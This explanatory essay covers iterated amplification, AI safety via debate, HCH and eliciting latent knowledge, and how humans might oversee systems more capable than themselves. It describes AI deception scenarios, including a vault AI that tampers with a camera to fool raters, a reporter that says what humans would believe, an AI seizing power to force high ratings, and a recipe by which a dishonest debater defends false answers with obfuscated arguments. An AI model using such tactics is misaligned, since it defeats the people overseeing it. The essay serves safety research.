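# What iterated amplification contributed to eliciting latent knowledge and later oversight theory

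## Iterated amplification, debate and latent knowledge in outline

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to do or even to judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the next model learns to give the combined answer by itself. The cycle then repeats with the better model. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, came up with the method. Nobody has built it at the scale he had in mind.

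Two other ideas came from the same small group of researchers. Debate, from 2018, is a training game in which two models argue for different answers before a judge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts its trainers can't check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked after OpenAI, posed it in December 2021.

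### The supervision problem

Machine learning needs a training signal, a way to score what a system does so that training can improve it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a few lines of code can compute the score. For labelling photographs or driving well, a person can supply the answer, or at least say which of two attempts was better. For some tasks, no single person can do either. Their examples include setting economic policy, securing a large computer network and designing a transit system. Waiting for the outcome is possible in principle, but for a transit system each new data point takes about ten years.

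In such cases, developers can reward something they can measure, and the easiest measure is whether the work looks good to the people checking it. In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's 2019 debate experiments, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist a reason to get lazy. They also cite a real case in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behavior because its human evaluators saw only a two-dimensional clip, where the behavior looked fine.

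Rewarding answers that look right is a decent substitute for rewarding right answers as long as the judge would notice most mistakes. The substitute gets worse as the system becomes more capable, because the system can find more wrong answers that look right, and training rewards these as much as right answers. Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that when nobody has the true answer to compare with, any scheme is likely to create incentives to say what sounds plausible to the supervisors rather than what the model believes is best.

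### Iterated amplification step by step

Amplification starts from the observation that people get more done with assistants. Call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify(H, X) for H working with several copies of X. One cycle goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q that is too hard to answer outright, and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers it. H asks another, and another, up to a fixed number.
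3. H reads the answers and writes an answer A to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X, over many such pairs of Q and A, until it gives something close to A directly, with no helpers and no subquestions. This step is distillation.
5. The improved X replaces the old one, and the cycle begins again.

One of the paper's test problems serves as an example. Suppose a machine shuffles a deck of 64 cards the same way every time, and H has a table showing where a single shuffle sends each position. H wants to know where the card in position 5 will be after 13 shuffles. H could trace it through the table 13 times, but only has the patience for three steps. So H asks a copy of X where position 5 goes after six shuffles, and gets 41. H asks another copy where position 41 goes after six more, and gets 12. H then looks up position 12 in the table and finds the answer, 30.

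X starts out answering at random, so at first its answers are no help to H. Alone, H can work out only two or three shuffles, straight from the table, so X learns those first. Once X can handle three, H can reach seven (three, then three more, then one from the table). Once X can handle seven, H can reach fifteen, which covers the thirteen above, and two more cycles get to 63. H never takes more than three steps. In the actual experiments, the cycles overlapped, a second model learned to imitate H's part to save labor, and H was a short program rather than a person.

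Amplification is for tasks that, unlike the shuffling question, have no answer that anyone could compute the long way. To compare two plans for a transit system, for example, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking about usefulness, cost and possible problems. The question of usefulness splits into questions about capacity, waiting times and the needs of particular groups of riders, which can be split further. What counts as a good plan depends entirely on how H splits the questions and weighs the answers, so X has to learn those value judgments along with the skill.

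*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's scheme, compares it to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that proposes moves and a slow search that uses the network to find better ones. The network learns to imitate the search, the search then runs with the improved network, and both get stronger. The main difference from Christiano's scheme is that Go has rules that settle who won.

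The loop improves X only if H working with several copies of X does better than one copy alone. According to the paper, even a 10 percent improvement from using ten copies gives X something to learn from. The larger assumption is that the improvement never runs out, which requires that hard questions can be broken into small steps a person can understand, a claim known as the factored cognition hypothesis. If it holds, repeating the loop indefinitely would approach HCH, an imaginary person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies.

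### The hope that trust carries over

The safety argument for amplification is an induction. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* presents it as a response to a trade-off. If developers reward a model for the eventual results of its actions, it may find better strategies than any human could, but it will be pursuing an imperfect measure of what people want. Training it to imitate a person is safer but keeps it roughly as limited as that person. Amplification tries to exceed human ability using only steps of the second, safer kind.

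Suppose the first model imitates a trustworthy human assistant. H then works with many copies of it, and the team should be about as trustworthy as H and much more capable. The second model only imitates this team. H then works with copies of the second model, and the process repeats. If no round introduces a new motive, the final model should also be trustworthy, however capable it has become.

The post lists three conditions for iterated amplification to work. Distillation and amplification must each preserve the model's alignment with what H wants, and at least some people must be able to get arbitrarily far by delegating, given enough time and memory. It lists them as necessary and probably not sufficient, which seems right, since even a small loss of alignment in each round could add up over many rounds.

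Distillation looks like the weaker link. A person can read the subquestions and answers in a training transcript, but the trained model doesn't keep them. Christiano and colleagues say that X may end up solving the task in a totally different way from H's decomposition. They count this as an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece is often much less efficient than treating it whole. But it is a problem for the safety argument, because H has overseen how the team reached its answers, and the new model has only learned to match them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with a safeguard at this step, in which the person and the model's copies also examine the model itself from time to time as the target it imitates changes.

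### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the team of assistants with two models that argue against each other before a human judge. Both models see the same question, state an answer, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks as the winner the model that said the most useful true things. The models improve by playing against themselves, as Go programs do. After training, a model's opening answer can be used without holding a debate.

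The running example in "AI safety via debate" is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one line of argument, not a full list of beaches, prices and temperatures. But two strong opponents chose that line, and if Alice's case had been weaker at some other point, Bob would have attacked that point instead.

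Filan (2021) asked Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, how debate relates to amplification, and Barnes used the same holiday example. Under amplification, copies of the model would work through all the branches, with one looking up flights, another looking up climates and another checking travel restrictions. In debate, the two models represent the tree of considerations internally and follow a single path down it until they reach something a person can check.

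Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question. The rules favor honesty in some ways, because both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and Bob needs to break only one step of Alice's argument, even if the rest sounds good.

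"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with a classifier trained to recognize handwritten digits from six visible pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. Then two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9 percent of the time when its opponent had to name the false digit in advance, and 74.4 percent when its opponent could change its answer along the way. This is encouraging, but the debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves, and the evidence in most arguments people care about is less reliable.

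### What the judge can learn in theory

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They place no limit on the debaters' computation and ask which questions such a judge can get right.

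Working alone, the judge can settle the questions in P, which are those answerable in polynomial time. If a model can give the judge a solution to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP. Adding an opponent extends this range. In a debate with two statements, Alice wins on question q if ∃x ∀y J(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that she can make a statement x for which the judge J sides with her whatever Bob's reply y is. Longer debates add more alternations of ∃ and ∀, and when the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE.

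Three classes come up repeatedly in the theory of debate:

- **PSPACE** contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **NEXP** contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time.
- **MA** contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time checker with access to coin flips can verify, with only a small chance of error.

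MA lies inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside NEXP.

The paper's example of counting primes shows why debate is powerful. There are six primes from 0 to 15, but Alice claims seven. The judge asks her to split the claim, and she says there are four in the lower half and three in the upper. Bob knows the lower count is correct, so he points to the upper half, 8 to 15. Alice splits again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to 12 to 15, and she claims one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob points to the second pair, Alice has to say that 15 is prime, and the judge notices that 15 is three times five. The judge has only done some addition and checked one number. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a range of 2ⁿ numbers takes n splits, and the judge can catch a false claim about a count that no judge could carry out.

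To point at the false half, Bob needs the true count for each half. Finding these counts is easy in this tiny example, but for a large range it may take far more computation than any real model can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* identifies the same limitation in the 2018 framework, which assumes that the honest side can simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies.

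Later work both raised and lowered the theoretical limit on debate. Barnes and colleagues raised it from PSPACE to NEXP with cross-examination, which lets one debater question a saved copy of the other, but their result still required computationally unbounded debaters. Barnes and Christiano then concluded that if the debaters themselves have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This last result is the most worrying for anyone hoping to supervise real systems.

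### Eliciting latent knowledge

ELK approaches the supervision problem from the model's side, by trying to get at information the model already has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault's sensors and actuators are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of the AI is a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the current camera view and a proposed sequence of actions. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose forecast people would rate highly, meaning a forecast that ends with the diamond on its pedestal.

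Unfortunately, people are rating a video, which looks good both when the actions keep the diamond safe and when they let a thief take it after tampering with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, uses the crudest example of such a deception, a photograph of the diamond taped over the lens. In a second interview with Filan, Christiano described a larger deception, in which the future is terrible but the camera shows a nice little village. Extra cameras might help for a while, but ARC didn't want to rely on them because a system that can fool one camera may eventually be able to fool several.

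The predictor, however, has the missing information. It correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the thief has left, and it could hardly do that without representing what happened to the camera somewhere in its computation. In this sense, the model "knows" about the tampering. A natural approach is therefore to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People would train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the truth. They could get such cases by having a weak AI run the vault, one whose attempts at tampering are obvious to anybody. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly in cases that nobody can understand.

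At least two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator answers from the predictor's own model of the world. The human simulator gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions.

To make the difference exact, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables joined by probabilities. The person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator computes the person's variable from the predictor's variables by finding the diamond among those points and looking up which human description fits. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor,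 feeds them into the person's net, and outputs the conclusion the person would draw.

| What happens | Can trainers label it reliably? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the video shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it, and a tampered camera still shows it | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which the training data can't include. They therefore have the same training error, and it isn't obvious which one the training process would find. But if a trick fools a trainer even once, the resulting label favors the human simulator, which copies the error, over the direct translator. The ELK report argues that the difficulty would remain even if amplification and debate succeeded in helping the trainers understand more.

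### Telling inheritance from resemblance

Christiano is an author of the main paper on each of the three subjects, so some borrowing among them is likely, but shared authorship doesn't show that a particular idea came from amplification. The best evidence is a direct statement by the authors. Irving and colleagues, for example, write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. A citation is weaker evidence because it shows that the authors knew the earlier idea, but people cite work for many reasons. The ELK report discusses amplification largely to explain why it isn't enough.

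Sometimes there is neither, only a recurring structure, such as a tree of subquestions or a model that learns from a slower, assisted version of itself. This is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. In the amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar to Expert Iteration and AlphaZero, two 2017 methods for playing board games. A later system with the same loop could just as easily have taken it from them.

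## HCH as a definition of idealized human judgment

HCH is the part of amplification that doesn't involve training. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, first posted in January 2016) defines it using an imaginary person called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question as Hugh himself would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. The name is also recursive, since HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

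HCH is meant to make a vague idea precise. People who want AI systems to follow human judgment usually mean something like what a person would conclude with plenty of time and help, not what they would say when tired and after five minutes of thought. Christiano calls this the person's "enlightened judgment", and HCH was the most precise definition of it he had. In another version of *Humans Consulting HCH*, he also calls HCH "a pretty problematic model."

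### Making the recursion end

Write H(Q, M) for the answer that a person H gives to question Q with the help of a machine M. HCH is then a machine M for which

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

M appears on both sides, so the equation may have several solutions. Suppose Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats whatever comes back. Then every possible machine satisfies the equation, because no one in the infinite chain of Hughs answers the question himself. A commenter on the post raised a worse case, in which a machine satisfies the equation by always giving a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that the definition has a unique solution only if every chain of questions ends. If a bad solution exists, he said, someone has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a training method to find the good one.

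The simplest way to remove the circularity is to number the levels, so that each depends only on the one below it. HCH₀ is the person working alone, and HCHₙ is the person with access to HCHₙ₋₁. Suppose Hugh can't prove a conjecture, but could if he had lemmas A, B and C. He asks for each of them. The copy who gets A sees that it would follow from three smaller lemmas and asks for those. Eventually some copies can write proofs outright, and the copies pass the results back up to Hugh.

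Even with a fixed number of levels, HCH needs perfect copies of a person, so Christiano also defined versions that a developer might build. If P is a prediction algorithm, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what the person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Another version, max-HCH, uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to look for the output that the person, helped by max-HCH, will rate highest. Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm it uses. Christiano guessed that max-HCH could probably be as capable as its algorithm and that HCHᴾ probably couldn't. This is awkward because max-HCH rewards answers for pleasing the person. He also saw a tension between safety and capability in both versions, since a more guarded person gets less out of the system but is more likely to keep it in line with their interests.

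### Weak and strong HCH

Researchers now call the 2016 definition weak HCH. In it, the copies of the human communicate only by passing questions down the tree and answers back up, so copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing that others had proved it.

Messages between copies also have to be short enough for a person to read. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which fails because the list doesn't fit into the first question. Ought, a research organization that studied how people split up hard questions, handles this with pointers, which are short labels that stand for data. A copy who sees only the label for the list could ask another copy to split it in half, two more to sort the halves, and a fourth to merge them. Each job can be split further in the same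 way, so no copy has to look at more than a few items.

Strong HCH also lets the copies talk to each other directly and use a shared memory. With these additions, they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Christiano later used plain "HCH" for this version. The extra power makes the system harder to follow than weak HCH, where an inspector can trace an answer down through the tree, because a copy may be acting on a note that a distant copy left in memory long before.

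### The arithmetic of a finite tree

Any real tree has to stop somewhere. If each person asks ten subquestions and there are five levels below the person at the top, the tree contains

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

copies. At an hour each, they do about 53 years of full-time work.

Suppose each copy makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, so that about 1,111 of them go wrong. If nobody checks the answers and each one depends on all ten below it, the top answer is right only if every copy is right. The chance of that is 0.99^111,111, or about 10⁻⁴⁸⁵.

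Checking makes an enormous difference. Suppose each copy puts every subquestion to three others and goes with the majority. If each of the three is wrong with probability e, and wrong answers always agree with each other, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. A copy with ten subquestions and its own 1 percent chance of a slip then goes wrong with probability

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 3e² + 2e³)¹⁰.

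At the bottom of the tree, e is 0.01. Applying the formula once for each level gives the last column of this table.

| Levels below the top | Copies without checking | Chance the top answer is right | Copies with three votes | Chance the top answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 90% | 31 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 111 | 33% | 931 | 98.5% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 0.0014% | 27,931 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 111,111 | about 10⁻⁴⁸⁵ | 25,137,931 | 98.1% |

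With three votes, the error rate rises slowly with each level at first, then rapidly after about a dozen levels. With five votes, it stays near 1 percent at any depth, and nearly all of that comes from the chance that the person at the top makes a mistake.

The calculation without checking is too pessimistic, since many mistakes in a real investigation don't affect the conclusion. Adding voting makes it too optimistic, because it treats the voters' mistakes as independent even though the voters are copies of one person. If that person tends to misread a certain kind of question, all three will misread it, and exact copies in identical conditions will agree every time. A second opinion is useful only if it is reached differently, perhaps by rewording the question, splitting it another way or testing the answer against something already known.

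### Three uses of HCH

People use HCH as a definition of good judgment, as a target for an alignment scheme, and as a model of computation. An objection can rule out one of these uses without affecting the others.

To serve as a definition of good judgment, HCH has to match people's intuitions about what good judgment is, but nobody has to build it. One such intuition is that an enlightened answer to a question should at least answer that question, and HCH may not do so. If Hugh is altruistic and realizes how much thinking the tree can do, he may decide that the most useful thing to send back is a cure for some cancer, whatever the question was. HCH's answers depend on Hugh's aims as well as his knowledge, so if he would mislead someone for a good cause, those answers might be misleading too.

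HCH has an advantage as an alignment target because it is made of parts that developers can try to approximate, namely a person and the copies they consult. Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew all the facts and understood themselves better, is a similar ideal, but it gives developers little idea of what to build. The usefulness of HCH as a target depends on how closely training can approximate it, how much that costs, and whether a close approximation is still safe.

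Researchers can study HCH as a model of computation by replacing Hugh with a simple program and asking which problems the tree can solve. The amplification experiments similarly used a short program for H. This approach gives clean results, but they can't show that a tree of people would have good judgment, because nobody can write down a person as an algorithm. Some later debate proofs handle the same difficulty by treating human judgment as an oracle, a black box that an algorithm can query.

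### What the factored cognition hypothesis claims

HCH gives a more exact form to the factored cognition hypothesis, which becomes the claim that a large enough tree of copies of some person H, each working for some short time t, perhaps an hour or a day, can answer hard questions well. For amplification to compete with other ways of building AI, the tree must answer them about as well as the most capable systems that developers could otherwise train.

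Without the condition that a person can understand each step, the hypothesis is almost trivially true of strong HCH. People can follow written rules for moving symbols around, so with enough people and a shared memory they could run any program, including a powerful AI that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then have no effect on what the program did. HCH is interesting for safety only if the people in the tree get results by understanding what they are doing.

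A commenter once asked Christiano for the hardest problem that an HCH tree with ten levels could solve if each person had one day and ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion copies of the person, who together work for about three million years. Christiano guessed that it could start with no calculus and get to roughly general relativity, if the copies could use pointers. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

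### Insight that takes years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same point in 2018. He asked Christiano to imagine copies of a smart person who starts out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stops existing. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses information about curvature without computing the full table of second derivatives. Yudkowsky chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let a person without calculus use the method in a design. He thought the copies could invent it only by blindly operating a larger program that contained the understanding they lacked.

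Christiano answered that people with only a short time each would still converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. He thought the disagreement was about whether thinking can be broken into parts, and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

Supporters of the hypothesis argue that every hard insight comes from a chain of easier ones, and they accept that the chain may be extremely long. By one rough estimate, a bright person who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in two billion years. In theory, a tree with ten questions per person and twelve levels below the top could supply that much time, because it has more than a trillion copies of the person, each working for a day.

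But a trillion people working for a day each are not equivalent to one person working for many days. Someone who studies calculus for a year comes to see problems differently, and it isn't clear how to convey that change in a message that a newcomer can absorb within a day. In strong HCH, people could build up the knowledge in shared memory a little at a time, like ants in a colony. This may well produce the right answer, but it brings back Yudkowsky's worry, because only the group as a whole would have the knowledge.

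Mathematics is probably the best case for HCH, because one person can ask for a lemma and another can check it. Translation looks much worse, since fluent speakers often can't explain why a phrase sounds right. Christiano has suggested that on such tasks the tree might have to rely on the fact that one pattern usually goes with another, without breaking it down further. This may produce good translations, but without an explanation that a person can follow step by step.

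### Errors, distortions and persuasive answers

The voting calculation dealt with random errors, but misunderstandings are harder to correct by voting. Suppose the person at the top wants a video site to earn more money. One group of copies proposes getting more views, and another group, which isn't told that the goal is money, raises the view count by counting each view three times. Each group followed its instructions, but nobody wanted this result. A hundred levels down, a copy may be working on a badly distorted version of the original request.

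Manipulative answers are another danger because they can lead the people who read them to repeat them. The universal answer from the discussion of fixed points is the extreme example. A brainwashing message that worked only if repeated exactly would probably stop spreading, since each person rewords what they pass on. An argument or ideology that people repair when it gets garbled could spread much further. HCH may be especially vulnerable because whatever persuades one Hugh is likely to persuade the next, whereas people in ordinary societies have different weaknesses.

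Christiano's remedies were redundancy, limits on what one copy can send another, and caution. The people in the tree would need to ask whenever they weren't sure what the person above them wanted. He thought this caution might sustain itself, since a cautious person tends to look for ways in which they aren't being cautious enough, but he called understanding this better one of the main open problems in his plan. Some mistakes may survive even careful checking, because a decomposition can contain a flaw that no copy can find, which is the obfuscated arguments problem.

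### Goals that nobody chose

The tree might also contain something that pursues aims of its own. People sometimes solve a problem with a flash of insight, which a tree can imitate by having copies propose huge numbers of ideas and keeping whichever scores best. But this kind of search tends to produce things that look good to the judge. Yudkowsky described a tree that, without anyone intending it, ran a clever evolutionary search for outputs its own members would approve of. He expected the search to find ways of fooling those members if they were ordinary people with a day to think.

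Yudkowsky's general complaint was that a system made of good parts need not be good. He compared HCH to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives fluent replies by following written rules. Similarly, training kind, honest people to operate a Turing machine would not make the program it ran kind.

Christiano agreed with a good deal of this. He said he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, so each round of amplification had to add ability without adding any of those pressures. He accepted that well-meaning agents could still end up carrying out a harmful search, and that amplification would then face its original problem again. Among other things, the overseer would need all the knowledge contained in the processes inside the tree, a requirement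 he later developed under the name universality.

Another of Yudkowsky's objections applies to HCH as a training target but not as a definition. He argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. An AI that could imitate people perfectly would therefore already be very powerful and possibly dangerous, while an imperfect imitation might lose the qualities that made the person trustworthy. Christiano conceded that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped that a stronger overseer could inspect each new model and that other techniques would find the situations in which it was likely to behave badly, but he described both as hard problems.

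After the exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought the approach was worth pursuing. Yudkowsky said a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, but he doubted that anyone could get the same result from imitations that each last a day. I think the safety of HCH still depends on the unproved claim that a tree can become very capable without anyone in it starting a search they can't understand.

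### More than a crowd of naive workers

Critics often picture HCH as a crowd of people hired online for small tasks, each of whom sees one question, thinks briefly and moves on. If the argument that HCH is safe depends on these workers' good nature, it is weak, because a well-meaning worker could hand control to a dangerous process without noticing.

A team of safety researchers could spend years writing a manual on how to split questions safely, testing it on many people, and training Bob, the human in the HCH tree, to follow it instead of improvising. In the extreme case, the team could write out 100 million possible questions with the subquestions for each, and this lookup table would take Bob's place. Bob is useful mainly because the table is too long to write, just as a trained translator replaces a very long list of translated sentences. The case for safety would depend on the team's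 preparation.

This is a better picture of HCH, but it loses part of the original appeal. Amplification was attractive partly because human good sense would deal with problems that researchers hadn't foreseen, and a manual is only as good as its writers' foresight. Bob can still notice a typing error that would defeat a lookup table. The more freedom the manual leaves him, the more he can notice, but the more the old worries about him apply.

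### The amplified human in ELK

The ELK report uses the ideal without trying to build an infinite tree. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the best way to train a very intelligent AI is to reward it for making delicious cakes. The resulting system, Cakey, eventually seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes ten out of ten. They hope instead to start by searching for instructions that would let an "amplified human", a person with AI assistance, bake cakes just as good. A solution to ELK would translate the knowledge behind those instructions into human terms. The amplified human would then score possible futures, and developers would train a safer AI on the scores. As in amplification, the judgment comes from an assisted person.

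Elsewhere in the report, Christiano and his coauthors consider a model that predicts the world extremely well, but in terms people don't recognize. They want to describe how people could identify the right translation into human concepts. They want to be convinced that a team of people, or a "debate/amplification tree", could carry out this procedure given enough time, though they don't expect anyone to have that much time. The tree has HCH's old role as a definition, setting the standard for a right answer that a faster method has to meet.

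### Passing authority forward

An appendix to the ELK report recurses on human judgment in another way. Suppose ELK works, but only for plain questions about the world, such as whether somebody has eaten or whether a camera is showing what is really there. A person still can't use it to ask which distant future is best. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the person choose somebody to decide instead:

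1. The AI considers many possible futures, and the person picks whoever in them they would most trust to take over. Call this delegate H1. Usually it will be the person's own self a day later.
2. H1 picks H2 from the same range of futures. H1 doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict the choice.
3. H2 picks H3, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI chooses its action now by predicting how much the last delegate would like it.

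Each choice of delegate is meant to be local. Someone comparing the person tomorrow with the door locked (H1) to the same person tomorrow with the door unlocked might simply notice that one of them missed a meal. The AI mostly needs to keep people safe and gather resources they can use once they have worked out what they want, so it doesn't have to predict the last delegate's philosophy.

HCH and this chain both define good judgment by letting a person call on other versions of that person. In HCH, the person at the top sends questions down, gets answers back and keeps the final say, while each person in the chain hands authority to the next and doesn't get it back. Delegates such as H1 and H2 can study, argue and build tools for years, so the objection that nobody learns calculus in a day doesn't apply to the chain. But a badly chosen delegate picks the next one, whereas Hugh can reject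 a bad answer in HCH. If each handover had a 1 percent chance of an error that nobody later corrected, a year of daily handovers would have only about a 2.6 percent chance of avoiding such errors.

The appendix compares the chain to a bucket brigade and acknowledges that small errors could send it off course. It argues that people already live this way, since their choices today shape who they will be tomorrow. This is partly fair, but in ordinary life a powerful AI doesn't usually act on the outcome.

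The appendix's remedy for deliberate manipulation resembles voting in the tree. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows somebody a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person devotes their life to making paperclips. They might never notice the manipulation, but nearly all the versions of them who saw one of the many other possible advertisements instead would think the paperclips a bad idea. So the AI should give weight to what most of those versions would conclude. The remedy can also fail as voting does. If most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, the majority would be mad, and the AI would need some other reason to favor the air people are used to.

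### Oversight without a good HCH

Some forms of oversight may not need HCH to have good judgment. In a 2023 discussion of OpenAI's plans, Christiano said this was true of recursive reward modeling, a method related to amplification and debate in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. He said the safety of the method, as OpenAI's Jan Leike intended to use it, depended on the balance of offense and defense between teams of weak agents and strong ones. Leike's example was whether a smart AI could slip malicious code past a motivated person who had an equally smart AI to help look for it.

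Debate can rest on the same kind of claim. If an opposing model can find the malicious part of the code and point to it, the judge doesn't have to know what an infinite tree of Hughs would think of the code. Developers can test whether the opponent does this by planting flaws in code and counting how many it exposes, but nobody can run the infinite tree to check its judgment.

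## The obfuscated arguments problem

In December 2020, after more than a year of experiments in which people played the AI debaters, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater is sure that an opponent's argument is flawed but can't find the flaw. Similarly, an opponent who is sure that a piece of code is malicious but can't find the bad line isn't much help, because whoever wrote the code can deny the charge and the judge has nothing in particular to look at.

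### Physics debates between people

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates about physics between people, because language models weren't yet good enough to take part. The debaters understood the physics question well and the judges knew little physics, which gave the debaters the kind of advantage a strong AI would have over its overseers. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by whatever means worked. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

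The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require more understanding than calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the plan was to show the transcripts to workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who tend to rush. But the debates failed even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debaters were good at avoiding the point. When one of them was asked an awkward question about ice of uneven density, he or she asked what the question meant and then asked the other debater a new one.

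The researchers dealt with these tricks by changing the rules:

| Problem | Rule change |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodges objections | Both sides list claims and objections, and the next round covers just one of them |
| True claims add up to a misleading picture | Debaters can also argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| A claim is neither clearly true nor clearly false | The judge compares two answers to a question instead |
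| A word changes its meaning between rounds | Cross-examination of a saved copy of the debater |
| A debater keeps returning to the same point | Choosing what to debate next costs a little of the debater's score |
| Overconfident answers win most of the time | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |
| The answer to one question depends on another | Each probability takes the author's earlier answers as given |

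The judges changed too. Later ones came from another online service, Positly, and had to take a short test on which they got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but probably couldn't work out the answer themselves.

Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed problems such as ambiguity by adjusting the rules, but obfuscated arguments seemed to need a completely different approach.

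### A wrong argument with no visible mistake

An early case came in 2019, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. Barnes believed that without friction the water from both pipes had to travel equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side then cited Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to mean that one pipe had higher pressure, so it should squirt water farther. Barnes was pretty sure this was wrong but couldn't identify the mistake.

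The judge could perhaps have accepted the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler and more compelling, but that would have meant weighing two large arguments against each other. Debate is supposed to narrow a disagreement to one small claim, an approach that is more likely to work on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a general recipe for such arguments:

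1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would really help to support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and support these claims in the same way.

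After many repetitions, the dishonest debater either has a true claim to defend or has collected a lot of false claims to use as assumptions. With enough of these, the debater can easily defend a false answer.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the method worked for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They also found examples in free-text debates, although the dishonest debater had plenty of easier tricks there.

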